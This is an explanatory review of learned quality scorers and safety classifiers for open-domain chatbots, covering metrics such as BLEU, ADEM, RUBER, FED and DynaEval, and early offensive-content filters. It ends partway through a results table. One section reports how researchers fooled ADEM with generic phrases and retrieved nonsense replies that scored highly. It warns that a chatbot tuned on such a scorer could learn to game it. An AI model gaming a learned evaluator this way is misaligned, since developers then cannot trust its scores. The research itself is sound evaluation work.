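# Learned classifiers for evaluating and moderating open-domain chatbots

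## What the classifiers judge and how their judgements are checked

Open-domain chatbots are programs meant to converse on any topic, with no fixed task. Their developers have trained two kinds of model to check what the chatbots write. A quality scorer rates a reply or a whole conversation for qualities such as relevance or interest, so developers do not have to pay people to rate every new version of a chatbot. A safety classifier labels a message safe or unsafe, or gives a probability that it is unsafe. Developers can use it to block a harmful reply before a user reads it, or to pick out conversations for human moderators.

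Chatbots of this kind go back to ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum created in 1966 to imitate a psychotherapist, but they reached a mass audience only in the 2010s. Microsoft's XiaoIce, released in May 2014, attracted millions of users. In 2016, as *Challenges in Building Intelligent Open-domain Dialog Systems* (2019) recounts, the Alexa Prize challenged researchers to build a bot that could hold an engaging conversation for at least 20 minutes.

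### Why a conversation has no answer key

Open-domain chatbots "can engage in conversation on any topic", according to a definition from the developers of Google's Meena chatbot that Skantze and Doğruöz (2023) quote in *The Open-domain Paradox for Chatbots*. A program that books restaurant tables is easy to grade by whether the customer gets the table, but an open-domain chatbot has no such test because many different replies would be good at almost any point in a conversation.

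The conversations researchers collect are less varied than that definition suggests. When told to "just chat about anything", people mostly make small talk. Skantze and Doğruöz sorted a sample of Meena's published chats by type of talk and found little besides small talk. The same was true of chats between pairs of Google employees, which Meena's developers had collected for comparison. Ratings of such chats are therefore weak evidence of how a quality scorer would handle an argument, a confession or a plan for the weekend.

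Before researchers trained quality scorers, they borrowed a measure called BLEU from machine translation. BLEU compares the chatbot's reply with a reference reply that a person wrote for the same context. It calculates what proportion of the single words in the chatbot's reply also occur in the reference, and does the same for runs of two, three and four words. It then takes the geometric mean of these proportions and lowers the result if the reply is too short. This version is called BLEU-4, while BLEU-2 stops at runs of two. A geometric mean is zero whenever one of its terms is zero, so without a small correction, a reply that shares no four-word run with the reference gets a BLEU-4 score of zero.

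This works fairly well for translation, where a sentence has only a few reasonable renderings. *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the early quality scorer ADEM, shows how it fails for conversation. In its example, one speaker asks what the other wants to do tonight, and the other suggests a movie. The reference reply is "Yeah, the film about Turing looks great!" The chatbot's reply is "Nah, let's do something active." The refusal is sensible, but it shares no words with the reference, so BLEU gives it the lowest possible score. BLEU also ignores the preceding conversation, so the refusal would get the same score even if the previous speaker had asked about good movies and it made no sense as a reply.

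A year earlier, *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) had used nearly the same exchange, but with the refusal as the reference and the enthusiastic reply about the film scoring zero. In both papers, an answer counted as correct only because a person had happened to write it down.

Liu and colleagues also compared BLEU with human opinion using the Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores agree on the order of items. It ranges from -1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical orders, with 0 for no relation. Suppose people rate four replies 1, 2, 4 and 5, and a scorer gives the same replies 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.9. The scorer swaps the middle two, so the correlation is 0.8. Only the order matters, so the two sets of scores can use different scales.

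The researchers asked 25 volunteers to rate replies from 1 to 5. They used 20 contexts from each of two collections of conversations, with five replies per context. BLEU-2 had a Spearman correlation with the ratings of 0.36 on casual Twitter exchanges and 0.04 on technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. The second figure is not significantly different from zero. When the researchers split the volunteers at random into two groups, the groups' ratings correlated at about 0.95, so the volunteers broadly agreed on which replies were good, and BLEU scores did not reflect that agreement. Even the Twitter figure looks high, because Lowe and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.04 for BLEU-2 on a larger set of 4,104 Twitter replies.

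An obvious fix is to collect more reference replies. Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, give the example of a caller reporting a break-in to an emergency line, where the operator might ask when it happened, whether anyone is hurt or what the burglar took. The researchers had people write four extra replies for each context in a test set, and scored each chatbot reply against whichever of the five references it most resembled. The Spearman correlation of BLEU-2 with human ratings rose from 0.025 to 0.208, a real gain that still left BLEU-2 a poor guide to quality. Nobody can write out every good reply in advance, either. The natural next step was to train a model to predict the ratings themselves.

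A model trained on human ratings can only be as trustworthy as those ratings. Researchers check the ratings by measuring inter-annotator agreement, which is how often different people give the same labels. They usually correct it for chance with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The correction matters most when one label is rare. Suppose two raters each mark 10 of 100 messages as harmful, but only 5 of the messages they mark are the same. They agree on 90 of the 100 messages, but two people marking 10 messages each at random would agree on about 82, so kappa is only 0.44. In the studies of chatbot replies, Liu and colleagues report a median kappa of about 0.55, and Lowe and colleagues report one of 0.63. Those figures are moderate, and raters also disagree about what counts as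 toxic.

### Tay and the need for a filter

The second job became hard to ignore in March 2016, when Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot designed to write like a 19-year-old American and learn from the people who talked to it. Some users sent it racist and sexist material, and Tay began to post the same. Microsoft took it offline about 16 hours after launch. Peter Lee, the company's head of research, then apologised for "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets" (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*).

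Users prompted many of Tay's worst posts by telling it to repeat something after them. A list of banned words might have stopped some of those posts, but it would not have caught Tay answering "It was made up" when a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened. None of those words is offensive, and the same reply would be harmless in answer to a question about the plot of a novel. A safety classifier for chatbots therefore needs both the conversation and the reply as input, much as a quality scorer does.

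### Scores, thresholds and errors

Strictly speaking, a classifier is a model that sorts items into classes, as an email filter separates spam from other mail. Many classifiers produce a score, often between 0 and 1, and the developer picks a threshold at or above which items are flagged. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) calls the threshold "a decision parameter, not a model parameter". Users can make the same trained model flag more or fewer items by changing the threshold.

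Precision is the share of a classifier's flagged items that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful items that it flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low. Unsafe-class F1 is F1 calculated for the harmful items, as it is here.

Take a classifier that gives two harmful messages scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones 0.6 and 0.1.

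| Threshold | Scores flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.9, 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

ROC-AUC, by contrast, does not depend on any threshold. It is the probability that the classifier scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one. The four messages make four such pairs, and the harmful message has the higher score in three of them, so the ROC-AUC is 0.75. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

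### When harm is rare

Most real traffic is harmless, so a moderator can receive more false alarms than harmful messages even from a fairly accurate classifier. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful. A classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest (its false-positive rate) will flag 90 harmful messages and 495 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
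| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The moderator receives 585 flags, and only 90 of them, or 15%, are right. F1 is 0.26. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, the same classifier would have a precision of 95% and an F1 of 0.92. Nothing about the model has changed, only the mix of messages. In general, if p is the share of messages that are harmful, r the recall and f the false-positive rate:

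precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

When p is small, precision depends mostly on the false-positive rate. Catching all 100 harmful messages in the example would raise precision only to 17%, while cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to nearly 65%. Accuracy is not a useful measure here, because the classifier classifies 95% of the messages correctly, while a program that never flagged anything would classify 99% correctly.

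ROC-AUC can also hide a large number of wrong flags. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) counts it as an advantage that the measure does not vary with how common positive cases are, and this does help when comparing models across test sets. But it can mislead a moderator because, as *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) explains, the false-positive rate can be low even with many wrong flags if there are a huge number of harmless items.

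Harm can be much rarer than 1%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, fewer than one in a hundred of the example classifier's flags would be correct. OpenAI compares the difficulty to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

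Error rates measured in an audit of a commercial safety service imply the same drop in precision when harmful messages are rare. For *SITO* (2026), a study commissioned by a software company, Tuzhykov wrote and generated test messages about fraud, bullying and similar harms, and sent them to the service. For English messages about social engineering (manipulating people into giving up money or access), the service flagged 92.5% of the harmful messages and 4.3% of the harmless ones. Precision on that roughly balanced set was 95.7%. If only 1% of messages were harmful, the same rates would give a precision of about 18%, and Tuzhykov calculates that it could be as low as 8.3% at the worst end of the margins of error.

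### Ranking replies and filtering messages

Researchers grade quality scorers and safety classifiers by different measures. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a research competition that included both tasks. The competition graded quality scorers by their Spearman correlation with human ratings of ten qualities, including empathy and relevance, and safety classifiers by ROC-AUC.

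Scorers and filters differ because people use their results differently. A developer comparing two chatbots needs a scorer that can tell excellent replies from fair ones and fair ones from bad ones. The developer can also average scores over thousands of replies, which largely cancels out random mistakes but not a consistent bias. A filter acts on each message separately, and all that matters is which side of the cut-off the message falls on, so how the filter ranks two messages that it lets through makes no difference to the user.

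A perfect filter could be useless as a quality scorer. If it gave every harmless reply a score of 0, it would rate "I don't know" as highly as a witty and well-informed answer. A model that ranks well can also be a poor filter. The service that Tuzhykov audited produced risk scores for gambling harm that separated harmful from harmless English messages perfectly (ROC-AUC of 1.000), so some cut-off would have caught every harmful message in the test without flagging any harmless ones. But the service's own rule for recommending action missed 14.4% of the harmful messages.

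F1 reports performance at one cut-off, and a moderation team may need a different one. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) compares a safety classifier with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose language model prompted with the same safety policy. On the researchers' own test set of users' requests, the classifier had an F1 of 88.8% and DeepSeek's model 88.5%. When each was allowed to flag at most 5% of the harmless requests, the classifier caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek's model 46.6%. The paper attributes this gap to the language model's probabilities, which cluster near 0 and 1. With so many scores close together at the top, a threshold high enough to remove the false flags also removes many correct ones.

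A threshold can also fail when the messages change. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, tested a Polish safety classifier on prompts unlike most of its training data. It still ranked harmful prompts well, but the probabilities it gave them fell so sharply that the old thresholds no longer worked. Choosing new thresholds on the test prompts caused another problem, because 97% of those prompts concerned crime. Flagging every prompt for crime and nothing else would have scored 0.910 on F1 pooled across all categories. The new thresholds also flagged every safe message for crime. Górski and colleagues then reset the thresholds with safe text included, which made the classifier usable on ordinary messages, but it caught fewer of the hostile prompts.

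## Models trained to score replies, 2017–2021

ADEM, short for automatic dialogue evaluation model, was an early attempt to replace BLEU with a model trained on human ratings. It still needed a human-written reference reply for comparison, but it could give a high score to a reply that shared no words with the reference. Most scorers over the next four years were trained without human ratings, and many were also reference-free.

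### How ADEM worked

Lowe and colleagues took 1,026 Twitter conversations and collected four replies to each, 4,104 in all. Of each four, two came from programs that retrieve existing tweets, one from a neural network that writes its own, and one from a person. Crowdworkers rated the replies from 1 to 5, with only one rating per reply so that a fixed budget would cover as many replies as possible. The researchers had also tried asking how informative a reply was, but raters agreed too little on that (a median kappa of 0.31), so they asked only about overall quality.

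To score a reply, ADEM first uses an encoder to convert the conversation so far, the reference reply and the chatbot's reply into three vectors, or lists of numbers. In the encoder, a recurrent neural network reads each message word by word and produces a vector for it, and another network combines the vectors of successive messages into one. Lowe and colleagues had already trained the encoder as part of a chatbot that predicted the next message in a conversation, so it could learn from conversations that nobody had rated. They then kept the encoder fixed and compressed each vector from 2,000 numbers to 50.

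The score comes from this formula:

score = (cᵀM r̂ + rᵀN r̂ − α) / β

The vectors c, r and r̂ represent the context, the reference reply and the chatbot's reply. M and N are matrices, or square grids of numbers, adjusted during training. The constants α and β put the initial predictions on the 1-to-5 scale. The superscript T means that c and r are written as rows, so each product is a single number.

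M and N start as the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, so cᵀM r̂ is initially the dot product of c and r̂. This is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, and for vectors of a given length it is largest when they point in the same direction. Training adjusts M and N so that good replies, but not bad ones, line up with the context and the reference. It minimises the squared difference between ADEM's score and the human rating, summed over all the training replies, plus a small penalty that discourages large numbers in M and N.

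The researchers trained ADEM on 2,872 replies, used 616 to choose settings and tested it on another 616. On the test replies, its Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.428, compared with 0.051 for BLEU-2. A version that compared the reply only with the context scored 0.366, and one that compared it only with the reference reply scored 0.352. ADEM thus kept most of its correlation with human ratings without the reference, which was encouraging for scoring live conversations, where no reference exists.

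A developer, however, needs a scorer that works on a new chatbot. Lowe and colleagues tested this by leaving one of the four sources of replies out of training and then scoring only the replies from that source. The average correlation was 0.145. For one of the retrieval programs it was 0.026, which is not significantly different from zero. Some drop is to be expected, since replies from a single source probably vary less in quality than a mixture and are harder to put in order. But later tests on other data were no better. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *GRADE*, ran ADEM on chatbot replies from three other collections of conversations. Its average correlations with human ratings were 0.128, 0.016 and 0.042. (These averages combine Spearman with Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves and not just their order.)

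### How to fool ADEM

In *Re-evaluating ADEM* (2019), Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues tested ADEM on short Twitter conversations whose replies human raters had given an average of at least 4 out of 5. ADEM gave these replies a mean score of 2.75, with a standard deviation of 0.34. The researchers then altered or replaced the replies and scored them again with ADEM.

| Reply | Mean ADEM score |
|---|---|
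| True reply | 2.75 |
| True reply with its words in reverse order | 2.75 |
| True reply with its words jumbled | 2.73 |
| Only the nouns of the true reply | 2.73 |
| Reply from a barely trained chatbot | 2.64 |
| Context repeated back | 3.03 |
| "fantastic! how are you?" | 3.18 |

ADEM was sensitive to word order, but it did not generally score reversed replies lower than the true ones. The two sets of scores had a Spearman correlation of only 0.49, so reversing the words changed many individual scores. About as many rose as fell, and the means were identical.

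The phrase "fantastic! how are you?" scored higher than the true reply in 87% of conversations. Lowe and colleagues had warned of a similar problem. People often rate generic replies highly because they fit many contexts, and a model trained on those ratings will learn the same preference. Some stock phrases still scored poorly, such as "I'm sorry, can you repeat?", which averaged only 2.65.

Sai and colleagues also attacked ADEM. They worked backwards from a high score to the reply vector that would produce it, then looked for similar vectors among 470,000 tweets. The replies they found had an average ADEM score of 3.62, and searching every tweet raised this to 3.93. People rated 250 of the top-scoring replies at 1.9 on average. A tweet offering an autographed copy of something scored 3.9 as a reply to someone who mentioned getting over a cold. Tuning a chatbot to raise its ADEM score could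 produce replies like that.

Lowe and colleagues attribute the tight clustering of ADEM's scores to training with squared error. Suppose a model cannot tell whether a reply deserves a 1 or a 5, and both are equally likely. A guess of 5 has a squared error of either 0 or 16, which averages 8, while a guess of 3 always has a squared error of 4. A model that is often unsure will therefore do best by staying near the middle. Sai and colleagues instead blame the way the formula multiplies vectors together, which in earlier research on other models had drawn the vectors close to one another. This seems less likely, because Lowe and colleagues did not update the encoder while training on ratings, so the formula could not have moved the vectors it received.

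The formula does have a real weakness, which Sai and colleagues also identified: it is linear in the reply vector. A two-dimensional example makes this clear. Let M and N be the identity matrix, c = (1, 0), r = (0.8, 0.6), α = 0 and β = 0.5. For a reply with the vector (x, y), the formula then simplifies to:

score = 3.6x + 1.2y

A reply at (0.6, 0.8) scores 3.12, and one at (1, 0) scores 3.60. Suppose both are good replies, and the encoder places a nonsensical reply halfway between them, at (0.8, 0.4). The nonsensical reply must score 3.36, the average of the other two, which is higher than the first good reply's score. Training can change M and N, and with them the numbers 3.6 and 1.2, but the midpoint will still score the average of the two ends. For any given context and reference, ADEM therefore cannot rate two different good replies highly and everything between them poorly. Sai and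 colleagues suggested that a non-linear scorer might do better.

### Training on real and random replies

Human ratings are expensive to collect. A model trained on them may also overfit to the topics and chatbots in the rated data, as Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri (2021) point out in *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics*. ADEM's poor results on replies from unfamiliar sources are consistent with this.

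The alternative was to let existing conversations supply the labels. The real next reply in a conversation serves as a good example, and a reply taken from somewhere else serves as a bad one. A scorer can learn from millions of such pairs without anyone rating anything. Tao, Mou and colleagues (2017), in *RUBER*, used this method on about 1.4 million exchanges from Douban, a Chinese forum. Their model receives a message and a reply, and gives a score between 0 and 1. Training minimises this quantity:

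max(0, Δ − s(q, r) + s(q, r⁻))

Here q is the message, r the real reply, r⁻ a random reply and s the score. The margin Δ is how much higher the real reply should score than the random one. If the margin is 0.5, the real reply scores 0.9 and the random one scores 0.2, the loss is zero and training doesn't adjust the scores. If the random reply scores 0.7 instead, the loss is 0.3 and training pushes the two scores apart.

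RUBER combines this score with a second one, which measures how similar the chatbot's reply is to a reference reply. The comparison uses word vectors, so two replies can be similar without sharing any words. Nine volunteers rated replies from two chatbots as 0, 1 or 2. For a chatbot that retrieved its replies, the trained score had a Spearman correlation of 0.434 with the ratings, the similarity score 0.321, and the average of the two 0.491. Taking the higher of the two scores gave only 0.355, probably because a reply then has to do well on just one of them. For a chatbot that wrote its own replies, the best combination reached 0.452.

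These results are close to human agreement, as Tao and colleagues say, but that was not a demanding standard. The volunteers' ratings correlated with one another at an average of only about 0.50 for one chatbot and 0.47 for the other.

A bigger problem is that a random reply is usually easy to spot. If someone asks about dinner and the random reply concerns a broken printer, a model can tell that it is false by comparing topics, without learning whether a reply makes sense. Chatbots rarely make mistakes that obvious. Huang and colleagues therefore trained their scorer, GRADE, on false replies that resemble the real one. They found some with a keyword search. For others, they drew 1,000 random replies, kept the five closest in meaning to the real reply and picked one of those.

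GRADE is also designed to track how a conversation moves from topic to topic. It picks out keywords from the context and the reply and looks them up in ConceptNet, a large network that links related everyday concepts. It builds a graph that connects each keyword in the context to each keyword in the reply. The weight of a connection is 1 divided by the number of links on the shortest path between the two words in ConceptNet, so words two links apart get a weight of 0.5. A neural network turns this graph into a vector. GRADE joins it to another vector from BERT, a pretrained language model that processes the context and reply as text. Several non-linear layers then turn the combined vector into a score.

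The harder false replies improved GRADE more than the graph did. On DailyDialog, a collection of conversations about everyday life, GRADE's average correlation with human ratings was 0.281 over five training runs. It fell to 0.254 without the graph and to 0.215 when random false replies replaced the harder ones. Although GRADE was trained on DailyDialog, its average correlation was much higher, at 0.579, on ConvAI2, where people chat in the role of an assigned character.

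GRADE still made mistakes that people would not. It did badly when a reply contained no keywords, because the graph then had nothing to connect. It also misjudged a reply that suited the topic but answered an earlier message instead of the latest one. Huang and colleagues also point out that training only requires good replies to score above bad ones, so the scores can differ from the scale that human raters use.

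### Scoring separate qualities

*USR* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) scores replies without a reference answer. It combines several smaller scorers, since a single score does not show whether a reply was dull, off-topic or badly written. One scorer measures how natural a reply is, using RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained on much more text. It hides the words of the reply one at a time and checks the probability RoBERTa gives each hidden word. Other scorers learn to tell real replies from random ones, much as RUBER does, using either the conversation so far or a fact the reply was supposed to mention.

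A model trained to tell real replies from random ones also gives a rough measure of how interesting a reply is. "I don't know" fits so many conversations that it appears often in both the real and the random examples, so the model should give it a probability of being real of about 0.5. A reply that fits only the conversation at hand can score closer to 1.

To combine the sub-scorers, Mehri and Eskenazi fitted a regression that predicted a reply's overall rating from human ratings of five qualities, such as naturalness and use of facts. They then replaced the human ratings with the sub-scorers' results. Although they call USR unsupervised, its weights come from human judgements. Raters weighted the qualities differently. One cared most about naturalness, for example, while another gave more weight to the use of facts. A developer can change the weights to suit a particular chatbot.

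Six dialogue researchers rated the test replies, with three ratings per reply. On Topical-Chat, where people discuss interesting facts, USR had a Spearman correlation of 0.42 with the overall ratings. The best word-overlap measure, METEOR, which also counts synonyms as matches, reached 0.34. On PersonaChat, where each speaker plays an assigned character, USR reached 0.47 and METEOR 0.25. One of USR's sub-scorers did slightly better alone, at 0.48. It compared the reply with both the conversation and the character description, and most faults in PersonaChat replies involved one or the other.

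Mehri and Eskenazi also report a correlation of 1.0 when they averaged USR's scores for each source of replies and compared the order of the sources. This is less impressive than it sounds, because one test had only five sources and the other four, and one source in each was a person writing especially good replies. Mehri and Eskenazi recommend USR for choosing between versions of a chatbot during development, but advise against using it to claim that one method is better than another.

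A month later the same researchers tried a scorer that needed no training at all. Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*, started from the idea that people's reactions reveal how good a remark was. They used DialoGPT, a chatbot model that Microsoft had trained on 147 million exchanges from Reddit, to play the part of the user. Their method is called FED, for fine-grained evaluation of dialog. It measures how likely DialoGPT would be to react with remarks such as "Wow! Very interesting" or "That's really boring":

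score = Σ D(c + r, pᵢ) − Σ D(c + r, nᵢ)

In this formula, c + r is the conversation including the reply, each pᵢ is a positive remark and each nᵢ is a negative one. D is the logarithm of the probability that DialoGPT assigns to the remark. If the logarithm is −12 for "Wow! Very interesting" and −15 for "That's really boring", the score is 3, so DialoGPT is about 20 times as likely to produce the positive remark. The researchers wrote up to four positive and four negative remarks for each of 18 qualities, and adjusted them slightly using ten conversations.

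The test used 124 conversations, some between two people and the rest between a person and one of two chatbots, Meena or Mitsuku. For each conversation, five crowdworkers rated three individual replies (turn-level ratings) and then the conversation as a whole (dialogue-level ratings). These ratings became a standard test for later scorers. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Very Large Language Models on Dialog Evaluation* (2023), for instance, used them to evaluate prompted language models.

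FED's Spearman correlation with the overall ratings was 0.209 for single replies and 0.443 for whole conversations. It did best on qualities that Reddit users comment on. Its highest correlation was 0.522, for how deeply a chatbot discussed its topics, and its best version reached 0.431 for how interesting a reply was. No version exceeded 0.116 for consistency. Mehri and Eskenazi explain that Reddit threads have many participants, who seldom point out that someone has contradicted an earlier statement, so DialoGPT had few examples of that reaction to learn from.

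### Scoring whole conversations

The human ratings in the FED data also showed that good replies do not necessarily make a good conversation. Meena's individual replies got an average overall rating of 4.19 out of 5, compared with 3.85 for people's replies. For whole conversations, people averaged 4.60 and Meena 4.11. Mehri and Eskenazi note that a reply that looks weak on its own can lead to a better conversation. A scorer that averages its ratings of individual replies would not capture this effect.

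*DynaEval* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) scores the whole conversation. It represents the conversation as a graph in which each message is a node connected to the messages near it. Each connection has a type that depends on who wrote the two messages and which came first, so the model can treat a speaker's answer to someone else differently from a return to the speaker's own earlier point. A neural network passes information along the connections, and DynaEval averages the results into one vector and scores it.

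DynaEval's training resembles RUBER's, but it uses damaged conversations in place of random replies. To damage a conversation, the researchers either replaced one message with a message from another conversation or shuffled one speaker's messages while keeping the other's in order. DynaEval learned to score the original above the damaged copy. It scored the original higher in 85% to 94% of pairs with a replaced message, depending on the dataset.

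A model's ability to spot damaged conversations turned out to be a poor guide to how well it judged quality. S-DiCoh, an earlier coherence model, picked out the original in 67% to 84% of the same pairs. But its scores had a correlation of −0.073 with people's overall ratings of the FED conversations, so it was no use for ranking them. DynaEval did much better on the FED data, where Zhang and colleagues compared it with several other scorers, including BERT-RUBER, a version of RUBER that uses BERT.

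| Scorer | Single replies | Whole conversations |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-RUBER | 0.195 | 0.248 |
| USR | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| FED | 0.209 | 0.443 |
| DynaEval | 0.264 | 0.482 |
| Human raters | 0.820 | 0.830 |

All figures are Spearman correlations for overall quality. The last row shows how closely individual raters matched the average rating for the same item. Mehri and Eskenazi removed outlying ratings first, which makes the raters look somewhat more consistent than they were, but every scorer's correlation was still far lower.

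DynaEval was better than FED at judging whether a conversation was coherent (0.423 against 0.251) but worse at judging how varied the chatbot's replies were (0.332 against 0.449). It did worst at judging the fluency of single replies (0.096). Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because DynaEval compares whole messages and was never trained to notice a missing or misplaced word.

### Learning from votes and replies on Reddit

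All of these training methods treat the real reply as the good one, though people also write plenty of dull replies. In *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried to learn which human replies other people liked, using three measures from Reddit: a comment's upvotes minus its downvotes, the number of direct replies to it, and the length of the longest exchange that followed.

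Popularity depends on much more than quality. A dull comment in a busy forum can collect more votes than a witty one in a quiet forum, and early comments get more attention than late ones. To reduce these effects, Gao and colleagues compared only comments that replied to the same post and appeared within an hour of each other, and they required a clear gap in popularity between the two. This gave them 133 million pairs, including some for a separate task described below. Their models, called DialogRPT, start from DialoGPT and give each comment a number h. During training, the probability that the more popular comment comes out on top is:

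P = e^h⁺ / (e^h⁺ + e^h⁻)

Here h⁺ is the number for the more popular comment and h⁻ is the number for the less popular one. If h⁺ is 2 and h⁻ is 1, P is 0.73. Training pushes P toward 1.

Given pairs of later Reddit comments, DialogRPT picked the one with more direct replies in 75% of pairs, the one with the longer exchange in 70% and the one with more votes in 68%. Picking by length alone got 60%, 54% and 53%, so the models had clearly learned something about what attracts attention. Among replies to "I love NLP!", "Me too!" scored low on all three measures, "Can you tell me how it works?" scored highest for starting a long exchange, and an offer of a free textbook scored highest for votes.

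The popularity models had not learned whether a reply fits the conversation. When Gao and colleagues tested them on pairs of real and random replies, the models chose the real one only 51% to 53% of the time, barely better than chance. This makes sense because every comment in the training pairs was a real reply to its post, so relevance did not help predict popularity.

The researchers trained another model to tell human replies from random ones and from replies that DialoGPT had written. They then asked five judges to choose, from each of 1,000 pairs of chatbot replies, the one they would prefer to send or receive. The popularity models' combined score agreed with the judges in 63% of cases. When the researchers multiplied that score by the probability that the reply was human-like, agreement rose to 79%.

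In the weighting that best matched the judges' choices, votes had a weight of 1.0, the length of the following exchange 0.48, and the number of direct replies −0.50. On a forum, someone can get many direct replies by asking whether "anyone" can help, but a chatbot is talking to one person. Gao and colleagues conclude that people preferred replies aimed at a narrower audience. *Proto* (2021) describes a chatbot whose developers used DialogRPT to choose between candidate replies, but they used only the human-like model and left out the popularity models.

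### How the scorers compared on other data

By 2021 developers had published many scorers, but had tested most of them on different data. It is hard to tell which of two scorers is better when one has a correlation of 0.47 on one dataset and the other has a correlation of 0.26 on another. Yeh and colleagues therefore ran 23 automatic measures on the same ten datasets. These included BLEU and other older measures, as well as ADEM and all the trained scorers above. *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022) summarises their findings that a scorer's performance depended largely on the dataset and that many scorers had trouble with longer conversations.

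In the developers' own tests, correlations varied widely between datasets. USR's correlation was 0.42 on Topical-Chat and 0.47 on PersonaChat, but only 0.137 for single replies in the FED data. One likely reason is that the first two datasets supply a fact or a character description for the reply to use, and the FED conversations do not. BERT-RUBER averaged 0.203 on ConvAI2 and −0.080 on EmpatheticDialogues, a dataset of conversations about emotional experiences. GRADE's correlations were higher, at 0.579 and 0.298, although it had trained on neither dataset. Those figures come from GRADE's developers, however, and the difference between the two datasets is still large.

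Yeh and colleagues list the choice of training data among the most important factors. They suggest that a scorer trained on Twitter may also work on Reddit, because both are online forums, but might do worse on conversations in which two strangers are trying to get to know each other.

Yeh and colleagues also tried combining scorers, and the workshop report lists the advantage of doing so among the findings that a research competition later confirmed. The reason is partly statistical. Take two scorers that each have a Pearson correlation of h with human ratings, and a correlation of ρ with each other. If both use the same scale and spread, the correlation of their average with the human ratings is:

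h × √(2 / (1 + ρ))

With h = 0.4, the average reaches 0.50 when ρ = 0.3 but only 0.41 when ρ = 0.9. Combining scorers therefore helps most when they make different mistakes, as FED and DynaEval do, and adds little when they score replies almost identically. This also explains why RUBER gained from averaging a score based on the message with one based on the reference reply.

A combination of scorers can still do worse than one of its parts if the weights don't suit the task. When Mehri and Eskenazi compared USR with human ratings of how interesting PersonaChat replies were, the full combination had a correlation of 0.017, while its best sub-scorer alone had 0.263.

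## Classifiers trained to flag offensive messages and filter replies, 2017–2020

Chatbot developers who needed a safety classifier could start with earlier work on abuse in online forums. By 2017, researchers had trained classifiers to detect abusive comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages, where editors argue about changes to articles. These classifiers worked well on Wikipedia but much less well on conversations with chatbots, so developers began to collect their own training data.

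### Wikipedia comments and the Alexa Prize

In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) asked crowdworkers whether Wikipedia comments contained a personal attack or harassment. Only 0.9% of a random sample of 37,611 comments did, which gives a model few attacks to learn from. So the researchers added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, and 16.9% of those were attacks. At least ten people labelled each comment, and their agreement was only moderate (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.45).

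Wulczyn and colleagues trained their model to predict the fraction of crowdworkers who saw an attack in a comment. If seven out of ten did, the target was 0.7 rather than "attack". This improved even predictions of the majority's answer. The best model's ROC-AUC was 0.966, compared with 0.959 when it learned from majority votes. A classifier of this kind predicted crowdworkers' answers about as well as the pooled judgement of three other crowdworkers did.

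The classifier took a single comment as input, without the surrounding discussion. The researchers chose this so that others could test the model by typing in a sentence and use it outside Wikipedia. The lack of context is a serious limitation for chatbots, because a reply may be offensive only as an answer to a particular question, as happened with Tay.

Amazon needed a classifier for the Alexa Prize, in which university teams built chatbots for the public to talk to through its voice assistant. Most teams took text from Reddit and Twitter, which contain plenty of offensive material. *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Khatri, Pan et al., 2018) describes the models Amazon gave the teams that year, including a classifier for sensitive content and several quality scorers. Some of the scorers were weak. The one that judged whether a reply was interesting was right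 83% of the time, but only 16% of replies were interesting, so always answering "no" would have been right about 84% of the time.

In *Detecting Offensive Content in Open-domain Conversations using Two Stage Semi-supervision* (2018), Khatri, Hedayatnia and colleagues trained their sensitive-content classifier on Reddit comments that nobody had labelled by hand. They started with a list of about 800 offensive words and ranked more than 5,000 forums by how often those words appeared. They then took 10 million comments from the worst forums as examples of sensitive content. Of these, 7 million scored above 0.8 on a classifier trained on Wikipedia comments, and the other 3 million contained a listed word. Another 10 million comments from the cleanest forums, with low scores and no listed words, were the harmless examples.

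The researchers tested the result on 5,929 utterances from an earlier Alexa Prize competition, about a quarter of which annotators had marked as sensitive.

| Classifier | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Word list alone | 99.4% | 24.6% |
| Trained on Wikipedia comments | 99.5% | 41.0% |
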